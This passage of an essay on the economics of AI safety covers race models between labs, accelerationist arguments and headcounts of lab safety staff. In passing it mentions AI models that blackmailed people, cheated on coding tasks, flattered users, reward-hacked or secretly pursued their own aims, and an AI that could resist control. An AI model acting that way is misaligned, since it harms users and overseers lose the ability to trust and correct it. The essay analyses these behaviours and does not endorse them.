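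With the same numbers, sharing doesn't solve the funding problem. The method is worth $240 million to the lab that develops it and $960 million to the four labs together. If the research costs $500 million, no lab will pay for it alone. Labs in this position would share their findings freely but still do too little research.

The argument depends on whether customers leave the industry after an accident or just change supplier. If they switch to a competitor they consider safer, a lab gains from a rival's accident and has a reason to keep its safety methods secret. Customers can easily see when one assistant refuses a harmless request that another will answer, but they would find it much harder to tell which of two labs is less likely to cause a disaster. A disaster at one lab is therefore more likely to frighten them away from both.

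Trout compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. He treats the industry's reputation as a collective action problem, because a company that causes an accident bears only part of the damage and other companies bear the rest. The industry's good reputation is therefore close to a public good among the labs, and each lab is tempted to free ride.

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there is little evidence on how effective these are in the long term. Their adoption is consistent with the idea that labs benefit from one another's care, but also with the simpler explanation that each company wanted to head off regulation.

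### A model provider and its clients

Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its competing clients shows how competition can raise spending on safety. The example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation may suffer or it may have to pay a fine. Tsoy assumes that nobody holds the provider responsible, so it loses nothing directly.

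The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Each company thinks ahead to the later steps when it makes its choice.

More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable cost, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β controls how quickly more data reduces the cost. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. N includes both the agency's own data and the provider's, but the provider's counts for less because it is less relevant to the agency's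 business.

An agency with fewer accidents saves money, and its lower costs let it take customers from other agencies. Those sales benefit the agency but not the industry as a whole, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profit.

Tsoy measures the similarity of the agencies' services on a scale from 0 to 1. With four agencies and a similarity of 0.5, a given cost saving in the model is worth twice as much to the agency that achieves it as to the whole industry. If β is 1, each agency has about 41 per cent more effective safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

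This may still be less than customers need. In the same example, the amount of data is about 6 per cent too low if we also count what customers gain from lower prices and more choice. With four agencies, the amount of data exceeds this second standard only when their similarity is above two-thirds. Even this standard leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. More competitors do not always mean more safety either, because as agencies enter the market, each sells less and earns less from reducing its costs, so each invests less.

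The provider's training helps all the agencies at once, but the provider pays for it before negotiating fees with each agency separately. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider recovers only half of what its training saves the agencies.

Suppose quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to an agency. Then, while the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by paying the provider to collect more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

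The provider's low spending does not necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies add their own safety training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and they cut back by the same effective amount if it does more. This full crowding out leaves total safety unchanged, but the industry pays more for it than necessary. Low spending makes the chatbots less safe only if the provider should be doing so much that the agencies need to add nothing.

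In this model, making the provider share the agencies' existing legal liability would not change how much anyone invests, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

Tsoy's model covers smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The smaller errors become predictably rarer as training data grows, and the travel agencies in the model bear the cost of them. Developers have no record of past catastrophes from which to measure progress, and most of the victims of one would be outsiders. Competition can increase safety among Tsoy's agencies because they lose money when they cut corners, but it can reduce safety in the race models because a lab may win the prize by cutting them.

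### Two firms and a shared disaster

An AI company also has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would destroy its own business. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when this is enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention.

Each of two firms chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only if at least one firm is above the threshold, and the danger may grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

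Fudenberg and Koh model a firm's profit as e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms develop at full speed, with pacing, in which they keep level with the safety threshold.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 per period (half the maximum speed times α − β), so both prefer to race if the danger from racing is less than 0.5 per period. A firm that paces while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of 1 per period (half the maximum speed times α), so it will slow down only if the danger is greater than 1.

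| Danger from racing, per period | Chance of disaster within one period | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above 63% | Only pacing |

(The chances assume that the danger is constant once a firm has passed the threshold. The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real danger.)

In the middle range, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the average danger is 0.9, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing after that, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on. If the rival will also slow down once the two are level, the leader earns more by slowing down.

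Unlike the labs in Gan's model, a firm in this model can threaten to start racing again if its rival breaks away, and that threat can keep both from racing. But a pacing strategy doesn't guarantee that the firms will slow down. If they are already far above the safety threshold, waiting for the threshold to catch up would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If the threshold rises at 0.9 of full speed instead of half, the two dividing lines in the table fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then have less to gain from exceeding the threshold, so a smaller danger is enough to stop them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms cannot affect how fast the threshold rises. Their result therefore leaves open who would fund the safety research that restraint depends on.

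Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm can see a rival's new model only when it is released, six months after the rival developed it. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, a firm could race in secret for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival could then start racing too, but could not close the gap.

Pacing fails even with a very short delay if the danger is in the lowest range, but can survive any delay if the danger is in the highest. In the middle range, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the discount rate from Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant danger, the longest workable delay is about 0.6 of a period when the danger is 0.9 and 0.2 of a period when it is 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in the labs, such as staff from the testing organisation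 METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

The firms in this model weigh only their own profits and ignore the public's losses. At a danger of 0.4, racing carries about a one-in-three chance of disaster in each period, but both firms still race because their profits grow quickly enough to make up for the risk. People outside the firms face the same disaster without receiving those profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account. The model also assumes that both firms know how great the danger is. A firm that wrongly believed the danger was small would race even when the true figure was in the highest range.

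### What the market will buy

Nielsen's rule of thumb is that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the consequences of a failure quickly and can recognise them. His main example is air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, though regulators are partly responsible. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told him that rear-facing seats would be very slightly safer, but that airlines will not install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong demand for safety in aviation, since the next available improvement was so small. It also suggests that companies forgo safety improvements that customers dislike enough.

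Nielsen expects many of the dangers of very advanced AI to be more like those of asbestos, cigarettes and air pollution, whose harms appear late or fall on other people.

By this standard, market incentives should produce most product safety. RLHF is good evidence, and Tsoy's model explains why competing clients may buy more safety than they would collectively prefer. The likely gaps are failures too rare for customers to notice and harm to people who are not customers.

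Labs also have good reason to fund safety research whose findings they keep private, unless those findings would mainly help prevent disasters whose damages exceed what a lab could pay.

Some shared safety research comes out of product work, and a lab may publish a method to protect the whole industry's reputation. But the market is least likely to fund research into rare, delayed or unprecedented failures.

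Restraint is the hardest kind of safety to sell, because customers who want better models have little reason to pay a lab to hold them back. It therefore depends mainly on the labs' fear for their own businesses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that fear is enough only when the danger is high and the firms have not gone too far beyond what is safe. Unless the danger is extreme, each firm must also be able to find out quickly what the other is doing.

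Nielsen adds that spending on alignment rises as AI companies grow, because much of the work helps them sell their products. A lab's safety budget could therefore increase every year while the lab still does little of the research that no customer pays for.

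## What accelerationists say about who will make AI safe

Somebody has to do the safety work that no customer pays for. Accelerationists who want AI to be both fast and safe may think this work is unnecessary, will happen anyway, or will be done by somebody else. They are free riding only if they want the work done and contribute less because they expect others to do it.

| What the person expects | Is this free riding? |
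|---|---|
| The danger is not real | No, because the person does not value protection against it |
| Safety comes as a by-product of building useful products | No, if developers do the work and customers pay for it |
| Faster progress is itself a protection | No, because the person sees speeding AI up as a contribution |
| Society and the law will adapt later | Sometimes, depending on whether the person would accept a share of the cost |
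| Other people are already working on it | Yes, if the person wants the work done and does less because of them |

Many accelerationists hold more than one of these views. If AI can cause a catastrophe, everyone benefits from preventing one, so whether a person is free riding usually depends on whether he values safety work and why he doesn't contribute to it.

### The danger is not real

In a June 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, Marc Andreessen called AI "far from a risk that we should fear" and said developing it was a moral obligation. His main reason for not fearing AI was that it has no wishes of its own. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

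This argument addresses only the danger that an AI will want to do harm. An AI that wants nothing can still cause an accident, and people can still use it to attack others. Andreessen (2023) also wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology, but that makes safety depend on what those people do.

Andreessen went further that October, claiming that a "mass demoralization campaign" had attacked technology for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). Read literally, his claim would count even the product safety work that companies do to keep their customers as part of that attack.

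Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a more detailed case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They are replying to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce AIs with alien preferences, and they cite models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. The Mechanize founders answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien.

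They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of friendly motives. They argue that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and that we should not believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. However, the good behaviour of today's models is weaker evidence about future models that could get away with much more, and the two sides disagree mainly on this point.

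In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the economist Tyler Cowen has proposed a different test, challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from these people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Their advice is consistent with their fears, since a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. Share prices may also be a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

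Some followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement co-founded by Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, have another reason to worry less. They care about the continued growth of intelligence and complexity, even if machines replace people, so they may accept that the danger to humans is real without placing much value on preventing it. Many other followers argue that technology has improved almost every measure of human health and well-being.

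Like the neighbour who prefers dark streets, people who sincerely hold these views are not free riding. But people who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still worry about other harms. Barnett and colleagues call flattery and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly) "certainly concerning", and they expect developers to solve these problems as they build better models.

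### Safety comes from building and using AI

Cars, aircraft and electricity became safer because engineers tried successive versions in the real world and corrected the faults. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer in the same way. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and they credit OpenAI's practice of releasing models, observing problems and patching them, which didn't require a complete solution to alignment first.

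Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will eventually fail because engineers get only one try with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The Mechanize founders reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages first. They compare an AI at these stages to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. In their view, such an AI could resist control in some situations, but people would have time to notice and respond.

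Their argument works only if people can recognise the problems when they appear. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) gives the example of a future model that proposes a business plan with a long series of actions and complicated code. If nobody understands the plan well enough to tell whether it would break the law, releasing the model and waiting for complaints may not reveal the fault. He thinks methods based on human feedback work well for current models but will probably fail for models much more capable than people.

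Barnett offered a possible answer in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that checking work is usually easier than producing it. People could therefore train a model slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help train a smarter one, and so on. A reader objected that similar chains of models had helped with chess puzzles but not when researchers tried to train the model that scores ChatGPT's answers. The reader thought such a chain might work if every model in it were well aligned and capable enough to reason carefully about what people want, but doubted that GPT-4 was.

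*AI Alignment is the Default* (Decker, 2026) argues that alignment research is "simply capabilities research" that fixes particular bugs, so researchers cannot learn anything deep without working on the systems themselves. Decker makes this argument against a proposal to pause once AI reaches a high level, use that AI to study alignment, and then resume development. But the proposal would give researchers advanced systems to work on, so his objection applies more strongly to an early pause.

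Accelerationists who expect safety to come from product development are predicting joint production, in which the same work makes AI safer and easier to sell. If they are right, developers will do the work and recover the cost from their customers, and the accelerationists are no more free riding than a driver who expects the price of a car to include its brakes. If they are wrong, the world will have too little safety because they misjudged what the market provides.

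### Speed as protection

Some accelerationists think faster progress makes people safer. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. For example, he credits the Green Revolution in farming with solving starvation and cites vaccines as the answer to pandemics. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

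The statement "We invented vaccines" omits who paid for them. Aschenbrenner uses Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines quickly, as an example of the concerted effort that alignment lacks. He compares today's alignment research to giving a few small grants to laboratories doing basic vaccine science. Even if technology can solve a problem it has created, somebody still has to fund the solution early enough for it to arrive in time.

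Other arguments for speed concern rivals. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen warned that the greatest risk from AI was that China would dominate it instead of the United States and its allies. Fudenberg and Koh list him, Aschenbrenner and Cowen among those who have argued that a developer who slows down will only let a rival press ahead. Decker, who would prefer a monopoly, adds that if the leading company slows down, others will catch up and everyone will face more pressure to take risks.

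In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, which supports part of Decker's argument. When enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent as the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But a slowdown that binds every company equally would leave the lead unchanged, so this is a reason to avoid slowing down alone, not to reject a common rule.

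Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz sees the concentration of AI in a few labs as a danger rather than a protection. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few frontier labs came to dominate AI. Open models let more people look for weaknesses and build defences, but they also let attackers remove the safeguards.

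Fudenberg and Koh also count Horowitz among the critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has similarly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Even if the accusation were true, the danger could still be real, and a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

Other accelerationists think that nobody can hold AI back for long. In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. The founders think companies will inevitably build AI that can replace human workers, so the only real choice is to hasten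 its arrival or wait for others to build it. In a 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

The Mechanize founders accept that people can delay a technology even if they cannot prevent it. A few extra years could matter if researchers used them to make AI safer. The founders' stronger objection to waiting is that it would postpone longer lives and much greater wealth.

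None of these arguments amounts to free riding. People who think that speed protects everyone see faster AI as their contribution. Those who refuse to slow down because rivals would carry on are not relying on others' restraint, since they expect none. If either group is wrong, it is adding to the danger, which is a negative externality.

### Laws and institutions will adapt

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that existing laws already prohibit most of the crimes people might commit with AI. On this view, courts and police would deal with AI much as they deal with other tools. Barnett expects even AIs whose goals differ from people's to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their work for property rather than overthrow governments by surprise. He thinks people might gain from living alongside such AIs because trade can benefit both sides.

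Taxes fund courts and regulators, and taxpayers usually cannot choose to let others pay. People who expect new laws and are willing to obey them and pay their share are not free riding. They come closer to it if they want a law but leave others to campaign for it. If they lobby against the law while counting on its protection, they make that protection harder for others to provide.

Adaptation also depends on having time to respond. Courts and lawmakers can learn from a series of frauds or small accidents, but they may never get the chance after a catastrophe.

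Aschenbrenner also expects society to react strongly to AI. He recalls that in February 2020 he and others despaired because nobody seemed to care about Covid, but within weeks the United States went from dismissing the disease to locking down. Although he expects a similar reaction to AI, he concluded that people should put much more effort into alignment immediately.

### Somebody else is already working on it

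There is very little direct evidence that leading accelerationists are relying on other people's safety work. Andreessen, Horowitz, Cowen and the founders of Mechanize defend speed in the statements above, but none says he wants more safety research and is leaving it to others.

Barnett comes closest, writing in his forum post that society's response to AI "will already be quite strong" without intervention by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. He thinks societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily, so more campaigning would probably push the rules on AI further beyond the best level. He found it difficult to name a technology that societies clearly regulate too little. A reader suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

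Barnett holds back partly because he expects others to do too much. A free rider would want more of the good if someone else paid for it, whereas Barnett thinks more regulation would do harm even if it were free. His remark is also about regulation rather than safety research. It is not a clear example of free riding, although he would be contributing to a shortage if he were wrong about how society will respond.

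Essays are poor evidence of how many accelerationists silently rely on others to make AI safe. People publish arguments because they have a theory to defend, and someone who assumes that experts are taking care of safety may see no reason to write about it. A survey could ask accelerationists whether they want more safety research, whether they believe others are doing enough, and whether they would contribute if others stopped. Separating free riders from sceptics would require answers to all three questions.

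In March 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote that outsiders see constant discussion of AI risk and assume that plenty of people must be working on it, a mistaken belief that would encourage such reliance. He had believed this himself a couple of years earlier. Looking more closely, he estimated that about 300 people worldwide were doing alignment research, compared with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers overall.

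He counted about seven people on OpenAI's team for scalable alignment, the study of how to control systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. The company had about 400 employees at the time. He also thought that much existing research was too abstract or relied on methods that would fail for more capable systems, so even a correct headcount could overstate how much useful research was being done.

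These were rough estimates, and Aschenbrenner based his claim about outsiders on his own experience and the people he met. He also attributed the small size of OpenAI's team to a shortage of good alignment researchers, saying the company wanted to hire more. Such a shortage can limit safety work even at a company willing to pay for it.

### Ten people waiting for a volunteer

A problem can go unsolved even when everyone wants to solve it, if people overestimate how many others are helping. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the basic difficulty in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but those who act do worse than those who leave it to others. Each person has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

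Suppose the benefit to each person is 100 and acting costs 20, or one fifth of the benefit:

1. A person who acts gets 80 for certain.
2. A person who waits gets 100 if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does.
3. Waiting and acting are equally good when there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody else will act.

When everyone behaves alike, the chance settles at 80 per cent, because everyone would prefer to wait if it were higher and to act if it were lower.

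With two people, each acts 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that both wait is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. With ten people, each acts only about 16 per cent of the time, which is enough to give an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine acts. The chance that all ten wait is about 17 per cent. If a person who acts loses a fraction c of the benefit and there are N people, the chance that nobody acts is c^(N/(N − 1)).

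| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Overestimating the size of the group makes it much more likely that nobody acts. If only two people could act but each believes that there are ten, each acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody acts is then about 70 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they knew the truth. Aschenbrenner's complaint about outsiders matters because people who overestimate the number of alignment researchers are likewise less likely to join them.

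The volunteer's dilemma best fits a job that one person can finish, such as warning a developer about a dangerous flaw in its model. Most alignment research needs many people, and anyone can look up what others have published. The group may also know who will act. If nine people expect the tenth to do the job and he knows it, he is better off doing it than letting everyone suffer. A lab or charity with a reputation for safety could repeatedly end up as the tenth person.

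### Relying on others without saying so

People can rely on others without deciding to. A driver who passes a fallen tree may assume, without putting the thought into words, that someone has already reported it. Similarly, an investor may read about AI safety every day and never ask who pays for it.

People who knowingly rely on others to provide a public good have a reason to hide how much they value it. If Sally admits how much she values the street lamp, Bob can ask her to help pay for it, so she may do better by claiming to like dark streets. Similarly, an accelerationist who admits that safety research matters can be asked to contribute, and can avoid the request by saying the danger is imaginary. A free rider could therefore say the same thing as a sincere sceptic. Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize have given reasons for their views at length, and there is no sign that they are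 hiding what they really think.

An accelerationist can also value safety without expecting AI to kill everyone. An AI accident like Three Mile Island could turn the public against the technology and slow its development, so people who want rapid progress benefit when others prevent such an accident. They could free ride on that work even if they sincerely reject the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

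We could more easily tell free riders from sincere sceptics if the people who now pay for safety work suddenly stopped. Free riders would lose something they wanted and might start to contribute, while sceptics would have no reason to. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone has a reason to act once they know that nobody else will.

### Innovation is undersupplied too

Andreessen makes an economic argument that applies even if AI safety is a public good. In his manifesto he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that people who create a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, with the rest going to society. Innovation is therefore likely to be undersupplied for much the same reason as safety research.

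Suppose a new AI model would be worth $100 billion to society and cost $3 billion to build. If the developer could capture only 2 per cent of that value, or $2 billion, it would not build the model, and society would miss a net gain of $97 billion. A rule that slows AI can make this problem worse, and much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients who die before a new treatment arrives. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

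Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovation across the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century. A frontier lab can also gain by taking business from its rivals, so the figure does not show that labs have too little reason to hurry. Suppose a model will be worth $120 billion a year to society, so that releasing it a month earlier is worth $10 billion, of which the developer captures $200 million. If the head start also raises the developer's chance of winning a $300 billion market from 30 to 35 per cent, its expected gain rises by another $15 billion. The developer then has more reason to hurry than society does, even though it captures only 2 per cent of the value it creates.

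Nordhaus also compared innovators' profits with gains in productivity, so his estimate leaves out the harm a catastrophe could do. A technology can greatly benefit people who don't pay for it and also expose them to a large risk. Whether to speed it up depends on whether its earlier arrival would increase the benefits or the risk more.

Subsidising AI for medicine while slowing the development of more dangerous systems could reduce the conflict. Some accelerationists doubt this would work. They argue that medical progress depends on the whole economy, including the factories and equipment that turn discoveries into treatments. In their view, general-purpose AI, the kind that worries people most, would speed up medical progress far more than specialised medical tools.

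If the two cannot be separated, we have to weigh the lives a delay would save against the deaths it would cause. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save more people now alive than it would kill if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the break-even point would be 0.075 percentage points. This comparison leaves out gains in wealth and health, which are a reason for speed, and the value of future generations, which is usually a reason for caution.

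Accelerationists can accept this kind of comparison. Barnett wrote that he probably would not cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by about 40 percentage points. He and people who want to slow AI down disagree mainly about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

The common rule in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 16 percentage points for each year of delay, more than 20 times the higher break-even point. But that result depends on Gan's assumptions that the starting risk is high and that safety knowledge grows quickly while AI development slows. If the risk is small, or if developers learn about safety mainly by releasing new models, as Barnett and colleagues believe, a delay might remove almost no risk and still lead to many deaths.

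## How many people work on safety at frontier labs

People who leave AI safety to others assume that enough others are working on it. Frontier labs could let everyone check this by publishing how many of their staff work on safety, but the leading labs declined when a journalist asked them to in 2026. Outside estimates of the combined number at the biggest labs range from fewer than 100 people to almost 400, mainly because they define safety work differently.

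### The available counts

The widest search for safety staff appeared in a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. When the labs would not provide figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, of whom 119 were at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a reprint of the column. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4 per cent.

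Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, counting people who align AI with human values, keep it secure or prevent it from triggering psychosis in users. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. Bug hunters are often outsiders, so counting them as staff inflates the safety share. But a search of public profiles misses employees who don't mention safety online.

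OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson the estimates were too low but offered no figures of their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

Two months later, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in Elon Musk's court case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter described how OpenAI organises its safety work and said about 200 people do it, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a report from the trial.

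A survey of AI safety organisations in September 2025 gave much lower numbers for technical safety research alone. It estimated that OpenAI had 15 people doing this work, Google DeepMind 30, Anthropic 40 and Meta 5. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one person. Each number is an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

In 2022, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* put the company's research staff at about 100 people on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

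| Date | Count | Source | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI: 30 | *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* | Alignment researchers | Approximate and now old |
| March 2023 | OpenAI: about 7 | Aschenbrenner | One team, for scalable alignment | An outsider's rough estimate |
| September 2025 | OpenAI: 15; Google DeepMind: 30; Anthropic: 40; Meta: 5 | Survey of the field | Technical safety research, in full-time equivalents | Guesses from public information, which can miss unpublished work |
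| March 2026 | Four labs: 373, including Anthropic: 119 | Olson, from Glass.ai | Anyone who might work on making AI safe for people | Misses some staff and includes some outsiders |
| May 2026 | OpenAI: about 200 | *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* | All of the company's safety groups | No breakdown by team |
| July 2026 | Z.ai: more than 10 | Future of Life Institute | Technical staff working on product safety | The company's own figure, with no upper limit |

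Four different people counted four different groups to produce the OpenAI figures of 30, 7, 15 and 200, so the figures do not show one team shrinking and then growing rapidly.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff they had on each safety team, counting each person once. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as filters that block harmful requests, from longer-term research, such as work on seeing what happens inside a model. This could have cleared up much of the confusion about how many people work on safety.

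OpenAI replied with the names of two team leaders and eight areas of work, including evaluating dangerous capabilities, reading models' written reasoning, and preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their size, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, and its team works on product safety. xAI was not among the respondents.

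Olson thinks the labs' secrecy about safety staffing suggests that safety may not be the priority they claim it is. A lab with a large safety team would have good reason to advertise it, so silence is some evidence that its team is small. But companies also keep staffing private to avoid helping competitors, and critics could use a published figure against a lab if the number later fell.

### Fifteen people or 200

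The survey's figure of 15 for OpenAI and Kolter's figure of 200 differ by a factor of 13. They are only eight months apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Kolter described several groups that do quite different jobs:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails, which stop a model from producing harmful answers, and on evaluations, which test what it can do.
- The preparedness team handles OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks.
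- The alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the model spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.
- Other teams focus on investigations.

The survey's figure of 15 includes only people working full-time to advance technical safety or interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It probably excludes many people who would be in Kolter's total, such as engineers who keep ChatGPT's filters running, investigators who catch criminals who use the chatbot, and policy specialists who decide how it should answer medical questions.

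The survey listed governance staff separately and put OpenAI's at 10. Adding them raises the total from 15 to 25, so policy work accounts for little of the difference. Guardrails, evaluations and investigations probably account for much more, but Kolter did not say how many people work on each.

The survey's estimate may also be too low. When a reader questioned the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author replied that they could be underestimates because the labs had been growing quickly. He added that the survey could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time. If 1,000 people at a lab each spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would equal 100 full-time staff, although none of them would appear on a safety team.

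Some journalists and researchers use the category "AGI safety", which Fortune (2024) described as techniques for ensuring that a future AGI system does not pose a catastrophic or even existential danger. This would include research on controlling a model more capable than its developers, but exclude most work on making today's chatbots polite.

The definition of safety work affects what a headcount means for the public-good argument. Guardrails are mainly product safety, although they also protect outsiders when they stop a customer from planning an attack. Long-term research is closer to a public good. If 185 of OpenAI's 200 safety staff worked on product safety and 15 on long-term research, the company could have plenty of product safety and still far too little long-term research.

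But the categories overlap. A team that trains a model to follow human values can make a better product and discover a method that other labs copy. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities before a release may also produce a public benchmark. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the research of two long-term safety teams that OpenAI dissolved, so dissolving a team does not prove that all its work has stopped.

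Glass.ai's estimate also seems hard to reconcile with Kolter's figure. If 119 of Glass.ai's 373 people worked at Anthropic and 200 at OpenAI, only 54 were left for Google DeepMind and xAI combined, yet Google DeepMind describes its own safety team as "extensive". Glass.ai probably found fewer than 200 people at OpenAI, either because it missed some or because Kolter counted jobs that Glass.ai left out.

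### Shares of the workforce

The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends on its total headcount as well as on the number of safety staff. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) cited a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Mint's reprint of the Olson column put Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000.

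Citing Anthropic's IPO prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives annual revenue per employee as $6.6 million, which matches that headcount and the $35 billion of annual revenue that Mowshowitz reports.

The table below applies a narrow and a broad count of safety staff to the same workforce. The narrow count is the 2025 survey's figure for technical researchers. The broad count is Kolter's figure for OpenAI and Glass.ai's figures for the other labs.

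| Lab | All staff | Narrow count | Narrow share | Broad count | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 | 15 | 0.3% | 200 | 4.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 4,000 | 30 | 0.8% | Not published separately | Unknown |
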